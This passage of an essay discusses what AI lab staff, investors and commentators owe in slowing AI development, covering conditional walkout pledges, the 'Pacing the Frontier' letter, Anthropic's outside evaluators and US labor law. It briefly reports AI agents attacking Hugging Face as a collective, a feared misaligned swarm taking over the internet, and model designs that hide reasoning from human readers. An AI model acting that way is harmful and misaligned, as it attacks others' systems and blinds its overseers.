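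Hubinger's post seems unlikely to be an advertisement for how powerful Anthropic's models are, because he leads the team responsible for finding the missing plan, and few people would promote their company by admitting that their own team is behind. His staying at Anthropic isn't much evidence that he is insincere, since a sincere person in his job might well think the team's work lowers the risk.

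On the other hand, the post may have done him little harm. In the 2025 debate, Soares guessed that a researcher at Anthropic could call for a halt and keep their job, because Hubinger apparently could. An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities wrote in the same thread that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a big improvement, and that voicing such views inside the company didn't do an employee much harm. If that is right, a frank post from someone at Anthropic is weaker evidence of sincerity than the same post from someone at a stricter company, and Anthropic staff who agree with Hubinger have less excuse for keeping quiet.

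Whether Hubinger is failing in a duty depends on facts missing from his post, especially whether his team does more to make Anthropic's models safer than to help the company race. A lifeguard who can't watch the whole beach should tell the parents, so that they stop relying on him. Hubinger met one obligation of his role by giving the public a similar warning. His decision to stay or resign has no bearing on whether the danger is real or how hard alignment is to solve.

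### Jaan Tallinn invests and Wei Dai refuses

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has worried about AI for many years and was an early investor in Anthropic. He says people often ask why he invests in AI if it worries him. His policy, he says, is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety.

Tallinn defends his investment in Anthropic partly by arguing that prominent AI founders can raise money easily, so without him the company would have taken more from venture capitalists. Anthropic would get the same $10 million from either buyer, but if the stake grew to $1 billion, safety charities may get the money if Tallinn owned it, rather than a fund whose partners may not believe in the risk. He also argues that his donations matter most if AI advances quickly, which is when his shares should be worth most.

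Tallinn partly acknowledges a weakness in that last argument. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and he accepts that his policy works less well if dangerous systems are only a short time away. Rapid progress may therefore make his shares much more valuable but leave him too little time to sell them and spend the money.

Wei Dai, the cryptographer who criticised heroic responsibility, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of its plans and its views on safety, and to avoid taking part in activities he thought would increase AI risk. He also feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

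Venture capitalists can replace Tallinn's money but not his reputation. He thinks it plausible, though unclear, that pointing to sympathetic investors helped Anthropic recruit its first employees. An engineer who feared AI might have reasoned that the company must be all right if Tallinn was backing it. Tallinn had hesitated over this and discussed it with Soares and Yudkowsky at about that time. He doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest. A critic suggested that investors with such worries publish them before investing, so that engineers thinking of joining could read them. This would remove some of the false reassurance with very little downside.

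Tallinn concedes that the criticism is fair under functional decision theory, by which he loosely means choosing a policy for everyone in a similar position instead of a single act. If every rich person who feared AI refused to fund it, the companies might have more trouble attracting recruits and gaining respectability. Wei Dai doesn't use this argument, although it would support his choice. He thinks people's values and judgement differ too much for one person's decision to represent many others', so he relies on common-sense ethics and ordinary game theory instead.

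Someone who cared only about profit would also have bought Anthropic shares, so the purchase is no evidence that Tallinn is sincere. His donations are better evidence. Grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he gives, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he says about half his giving doesn't appear there. Wei Dai's refusal to invest probably cost him a lot of money, since Anthropic's value has grown so much, but outsiders must rely mostly on his own account of it.

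Both choices make sense for the person who made them. Wei Dai contributes mainly through his judgement, which owning shares could distort. Tallinn contributes mainly through money, and his policy is good if he sells in time and doesn't let the shares soften what he says about the company.

### What commentators owe

Most people who write or broadcast about AI risk have no such offer to refuse or laboratory to leave. Rob Wiblin, hosting an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued that some of their work is badly needed. He wants more people to hold AI companies to account, including employees who object loudly, journalists who investigate, and well-informed outsiders who explain what a company is doing wrong. He thinks this work has achieved a lot with modest effort, because many employees want to do the right thing and the companies are afraid of losing them, and that it works faster than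 legislation.

His first example is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had quietly been circulating. It would have let the federal government halt a training run only if the Commerce Secretary personally took a detailed case to a single court in Washington, and each order would have expired after 45 days. It would also have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. After heavy criticism online, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better, and the company promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law. Wiblin thinks the promised changes are too small, since states still wouldn't be able to stop a dangerous training run. Even so, the critics seem to have changed a frontier company's position on a legal question that could one day matter enormously, without doing any alignment research. Such advocacy helps reduce the risk, so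 people who do it well satisfy the contribution claim.

Good public advocacy starts with accuracy. The leaked draft lists the power to halt a dangerous model among the powers states would lose, but a drafting gap leaves that clause without effect. Wiblin suspects that Anthropic meant to take the power away, yet he tells his audience that states would keep it under the text as written. He is similarly careful about OpenAI, which had just fired three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings. They say the company gave each of them a different, weak reason. It later cited a bigger breach of trust without explaining it. Wiblin thinks the first explanations were probably pretexts but calls the real motive unclear. Saying that OpenAI fired the researchers for speaking out would go beyond that evidence.

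Commentators should also disclose their interests, including ones that are easy to overlook, so that readers can allow for them. Because Tallinn pays for safety work out of AI investments, an analyst at a charity he funds may depend on Anthropic's share price even if the analyst owns no shares. A newsletter writer may find that his most frightening posts bring in the most subscribers.

A commentator doesn't have to satisfy a press office, so he has less excuse than Nanda for leaving out his actual view. If he puts the risk at 10%, he should write that rather than "AI will kill us all" to attract readers or "some experts are concerned" to seem respectable. If he campaigns for testing standards but would prefer a worldwide halt, he can add a sentence saying so.

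A writer should take the most care over what he urges other people to do, because they will bear the consequences. If an essay persuades 20 engineers to resign, they lose their salaries while the writer gains a reputation for influence. The advice could be right for most of them but wrong for the one who runs tests that nobody else can run. Wiblin makes a smaller request of Anthropic's staff, that they tell the company its bill is a bad idea. A writer who believes the case is strong enough to ask strangers to quit could put some of his own income into a fund for their legal fees and lost wages.

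## Commitments that bind only if others join

An engineer who walks out of a frontier company alone may delay its next model by a few days and lose her job. If 300 engineers at the leading companies walked out together, they might delay every frontier model by months. Each engineer could therefore have a very good reason to walk out if the others do, but little reason to go first.

### When everyone chooses well and the result is still bad

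In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), the philosopher Donald Regan described two people who each have a button. If both push, the result is worth 10. If neither pushes, it is worth 6, and if only one pushes, it is worth nothing. If each expects the other not to push, each does best by not pushing either, since pushing alone would turn 6 into 0. Neither has made a mistake, given what the other is doing, but together they get 6 when they could have had 10.

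Work on frontier AI may have the same structure. According to the case against unilateral stopping, everyone is worse off if only the careful people stop, because the careless ones carry on. If both groups stop, everyone may be much better off. The employees can then be obliged to stop together even though none of them is individually obliged to stop.

Regan advised each person to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating, which requires first finding out who is willing. The philosopher Virginia Held made a related point in 1970 with the case of a man trapped and bleeding under a collapsed building. Three strangers could free him together, but it isn't obvious how, and they disagree until he dies. Held thought that people in this position can be to blame for not organising themselves to choose a method, even though they may not be to blame for missing the right one.

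An employee's duty to help form a group is a duty of this kind. She can ask colleagues what they would do, answer a survey honestly, or tell people on what terms she would stop. This takes a few evenings, so even the moderate version of Singer's principle supports it. If she asks 20 colleagues and all refuse, she has done what this duty requires, although she may have other reasons to leave. The duty also depends on whether stopping together would do good. Someone who thinks that even a joint halt would let worse people take the lead has no duty to organise one, but she can still tell her colleagues what would change her mind.

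### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios, the signatories acknowledge that no single company can realistically slow down alone. They want the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories include Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

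akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day. It has 867 names and 267 anonymous signatures. The total reached 1,224 by the next day, when Mowshowitz wrote about it, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave it as 1,324.

The signatories want the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary, but they don't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Their request doesn't specify who would decide that slowing down had become necessary, and it doesn't commit them to anything at work. A signatory can start a large training run the day after signing without breaking her word, and she can still do so if the government ignores the letter.

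Signing was also fairly safe, because management largely approved. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Even so, nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names. If managers disliked an effort, more people would probably join anonymously or not join at all.

The letter does help with Regan's problem, because each signatory now knows that more than a thousand others want a way to slow down. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had earlier used a letter for the same purpose. They believed that the US Department of War was playing AI companies off against one another to get them to drop their ethical limits. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. But you can know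 that a colleague wants a way to slow down without knowing whether she would stop work if you did.

### What Anthropic promised on its own

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan with the same aim. He had two new reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

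- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step on its own. This was also the step that it could take without falling behind, because evaluators don't by themselves slow a company down. Amodei left the slowing itself to the second and third steps, which depend on other companies and governments. Some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult, he wrote, and would need government support. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed his call, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with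 it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The first step still matters for the other two. If one company promises to slow down when its rival does, someone has to check whether the rival has slowed, and outsiders can't tell from a press release. Evaluators working inside both companies could settle much of the dispute that Irving expects over whether a rival has "substantially" slowed.

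Anthropic has kept part of this commitment. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, it announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

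Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest, where evaluators study narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Excluding model architecture leaves a serious gap. Some designs make a model's reasoning much harder for people to read, and a team that can't see the architecture might not learn that the company had switched to one. Mowshowitz thinks the companies have fallen short of the full access they promised because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

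Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) are weaker evidence of a broken promise than they first appear. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that this review began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the missing details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A better test will be how much Anthropic removes from the embedded team's first report.

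Amodei (2026) went a little further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but by then Anthropic had delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks without waiting for other companies to do the same. It had also begun waiting 14 days after training a new model before using it for capabilities research on the next one, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei wants the law to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company. The difference between 14 days and 60 is a rough measure of how much more Anthropic will do if its rivals must do the same than it will do alone.

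Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic has dropped a stronger promise before. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who works on AI policy, that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but Anthropic itself would judge whether that condition had been met.

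In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doesn't think the industry should judge itself at all. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in first place loses less from a general slowdown than one in third place. But this doesn't make the proposal wrong. Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't enough, since a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.

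### A pledge among researchers

A proposal from May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, would leave companies out of the decision. Each researcher would promise to stop capabilities work for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier company made the same promise. The provisional list of companies is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Researchers could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety work.

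One inspiration was the moratorium on mirror life, in which biologists voluntarily gave up plans to build organisms from mirror-image molecules because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. Stopping was much easier for them, though, because nobody was paying them millions of dollars to continue.

The plan starts with a survey asking employees at the companies whether any version of the pledge would attract them and what would stop them from signing. If enough were interested, organisers would build a secure website. Pledgers would give their real names and prove where they work, but the site would publish only the number of pledges at each company, with the companies' names disguised. It would reveal the pledgers' identities only once every company reached N.

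The author couldn't lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it up. The survey would be useful even without the pledge, because lawmakers should know if 400 people at five companies would stop for two months, and campaigners should know if only six would.

It would also help to ask each person how many others must commit before she will. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in 1978 by imagining a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others have started. If those numbers run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person starts, the second joins her, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person whose number is 1 is replaced by someone whose number is 2, the first person riots alone, even though the rest of the crowd is unchanged.

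Recruiting openly for a walkout can fail in the same way. Confidential pledges avoid this, because an organiser who can see all 100 numbers would notice that everyone's condition would be met if they all acted at once. The May proposal uses the same N for everyone, which is simpler but excludes people who would join only a larger group.

Verification is the hardest practical problem. The author doesn't think any method of confirming a work email address is risk-free, and a leak would give an employer a list of the staff most willing to strike. Some companies are also said to check quietly how often each employee opened a document that later leaked, on the theory that a person agonising over a leak rereads the evidence. Once the pledge takes effect, somebody must check that people have stopped, which is difficult if they are at their desks and say they are doing safety work.

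Other barriers are personal. Pledgers could lose their jobs, and some couldn't afford several months without pay. In the United States, a researcher on an H-1B work visa who loses her job has about 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers may draw attention from their government as well as their employer. Some people would refuse to pledge because they don't think a walkout would achieve anything.

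### Which cost the pledge removes

Suppose that stopping a dangerous project takes 30 people. Each person who takes part loses 1, and if the project stops, everyone gains 10, including those who didn't take part. One employee, Lena, thinks there is an 85% chance that fewer than 29 others will act, a 5% chance that exactly 29 will, and a 10% chance that 30 or more will. The table compares her options with staying at work.

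| Others who take part | Chance | Walking out whatever happens | Pledging conditionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 29 | 0.85 | −1 | 0 |
| Exactly 29 | 0.05 | +9 | +9 |
| 30 or more | 0.10 | −1 | −1 |
| Expected gain | | −0.50 | +0.35 |

If Lena walks out regardless of what the others do, her expected gain is 0.05 × 9 − 0.10 − 0.85 = −0.50. If she pledges, it is 0.05 × 9 − 0.10 = +0.35. The difference of 0.85 is the loss from joining a walkout that fails. She avoids that loss by pledging, because nobody walks out if too few people pledge.

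Under the pledge, Lena would still lose 0.10 by giving up her salary. If at least 30 others have signed, the project stops without her, so she would do better to keep her salary and still benefit. If the chance of this rose above 45% while the chance of exactly 29 others signing stayed at 5%, she would expect to lose more than she gained by pledging. So when a pledge looks certain to succeed, the people whose support made it look certain may decide not to sign. Organisers could require all 100 eligible people to sign, so that nobody could benefit without signing, but then a single refusal would prevent the pledge from taking effect.

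Lena may also care about other people. Suppose 100 people would each gain 10. A 5% chance of securing all of that is worth 50, far more than the 1 she would lose by walking out, so it seems that she should walk out without a pledge unless her absence does harm. It may do harm if fewer than 29 others act, for example because she runs safety tests that nobody else can run. If that harm is 70, walking out has an expected value of 50 − 1 − 59.5 = −10.5. Pledging is still worth almost 50, as long as her absence does no harm once the project has stopped. So the pledge can help people worried about their rent and also people who care about everyone. The latter have less reason to free-ride, since they can regard taking part as their fair share.

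Reducing what people lose by walking out can do as much as making the walkout conditional. If a fund covered four-fifths of Lena's loss, walking out without a pledge would be worth 0.05 × 9.8 − 0.95 × 0.2 = +0.30. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought back Sam Altman, and he returned within days. They had no union and no secure website, but each of them risked very little because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Nobody has made a similar offer to people who want to slow AI down.

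### Broken promises and absent companies

The table assumes that everyone who pledges keeps her word. If each of 30 pledgers has a 95% chance of doing so, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all 30 stop is only 21%. If organisers who need 30 people wait for 35 pledges, the chance that at least 30 stop is about 99%. But each of the 35 can then tell herself that the walkout has people to spare, and it fails if six of them stay at work for that reason. Decisions like these also aren't independent in practice, since people who see colleagues going back to work tend to follow them.

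A pledge that is safe to make gives less evidence of sincerity than a resignation does, because someone may sign it believing that it will never bind her. If the condition is met and she stops work, that is stronger evidence, because she has given something up. Publishing the names once the pledge takes effect gives signatories a reason to keep their promise, since everyone in their field can see who carries on.

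Companies also break promises to each other, and they have more ways to do it. A company could stop its largest training run but move the staff to a project with a different name. Its researchers would probably notice first, which is a reason to include staff as well as executives in any agreement.

Requiring every company to reach N causes a separate problem. Suppose the five non-Chinese companies on the list each have an 80% chance of reaching N, and the two Chinese companies each have a 10% chance. If the chances are independent, all seven reach N about one time in 300. Without the Chinese companies, the other five all reach it about one time in three.

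Leaving companies out is reasonable only if the stop is short. In May 2026 a reader of *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* estimated that the companies he trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI to join. If a rival is five months behind and keeps its old speed, a three-month stop leaves it two months behind, but a year-long stop puts it seven months ahead. The rival would probably slow down somewhat without leading models to learn from, as ChinaTalk expects of Chinese companies. Still, a first pledge should probably last two or three months, which could be long enough to make governments pay attention, though not to solve alignment.

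### Organising at work

Scott Alexander, who argued against unilateral stopping, suggested in November 2026 that worried employees who plan to stay should organise instead, whether or not they call the result a union. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already supports employees who are interested in organising and is looking into other ways of doing it.

Alexander's main reason is that AI researchers have far more bargaining power than most workers. A café chain can replace a striking barista within days, but top AI researchers can be worth tens of millions of dollars each, and a company would struggle to replace a dozen of them at once. Many safety issues are also workplace issues, such as whistleblower protection, outside audits and the size of the safety team. He thinks a good first issue would be AI systems that take over AI research, because they threaten the jobs of colleagues who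 don't worry about extinction.

An organisation could also make company promises more credible. For example, staff could demand that evaluators get employee-level access by a fixed date, and object publicly if the company missed it. Alexander thinks this would help even executives who mean what they say, because nobody inside the company can currently hold them to their promises.

Alexander's most ambitious idea is for staff at different companies to make agreements that their employers can't. Suppose OpenAI's managers want researchers to build a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers of a model repeatedly and can do more of its reasoning where people can't read it. The managers argue that Anthropic will build one otherwise. OpenAI's employees could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if their own company tried it. If they would, both groups can refuse,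 and neither company has to fear that the other will get ahead. Because this conditional pledge covers only one design, it needs fewer people than a general walkout and is easier to check. Alexander concedes that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the model.

### What American law protects

Alexander is right that workers in the United States don't need a recognised union. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activities" for mutual aid or protection. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union machinists whose employer had fired them for walking out of a freezing workshop.

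But the Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement in tasks such as hiring, disciplining or directing others. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court also excluded managers who shape company policy. So the Act may well not protect some of the people with the most bargaining power, such as a senior researcher who runs a team of 12.

The form of the protest also matters, because the law generally protects employees who stop work completely but not those who keep working for pay and refuse part of the job. An engineer who comes in every day but won't work on looped transformers is in a weaker legal position than one who stops work altogether. So are pledgers who come in and do only safety work, although that probably seems to them like the more moderate choice.

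Whether the law protects a strike also depends on its purpose. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that employees are protected when they act on matters beyond their own workplace, but not when the cause is too remote from their interests as employees. A strike over safety staffing or automated jobs has a reasonable claim to protection, but a strike to save humanity probably doesn't, and Alexander says much the same. Even when a strike over pay or staffing is protected, *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938) allows the company to hire permanent replacements. Alexander describes this as firing the strikers afterwards, but replaced strikers keep a right to return when suitable jobs open up.

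His claim about antitrust law needs more qualification. Two rival companies that agreed to delay a product could be breaking the law, and he says that negotiations between unions get less scrutiny. That is broadly true when workers act without employers and in their own interests as workers. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), however, the Supreme Court held that an electricians' union lost its exemption by joining with manufacturers and contractors to keep competitors out of the New York market. An agreement over looped transformers that both chief executives quietly welcomed could look similar, and it would concern the product more than anyone's pay or hours. The deal is legally safest when management really opposes it, which makes it less useful to executives who would like to slow down but feel unable to.

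Alexander acknowledges that his example may be on the edge of the law. He would still be excited to see someone try it, partly because AGI might arrive before a court case ended. That is a poor reason for an individual to take part, since she would have to pay a lawyer in the meantime. These rules are also American. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, protection for strikers depends largely on a union holding a formal ballot over a dispute with their own employer.

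### How long staff will be hard to replace

A walkout works only while the company needs the people who walk out, and AI is beginning to reduce that need. METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and by October 2026 it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to The Indian Express, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as without AI. If that figure is taken literally, a company that lost nine in ten of these employees would still get 1.2 times as much work done as all of them could do without AI.

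Those reports come from informal polls and interviews, and if a company's researchers were all really 12 times as productive, it should probably be improving its models by more than 1.9 times. METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, so for now a few dozen senior people could still cause a serious delay. Alexander thinks automation could start to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027. Setting up the May proposal would require a survey, an ethics review, a secure website and several hundred signatures, so its organisers would have to begin almost at once.
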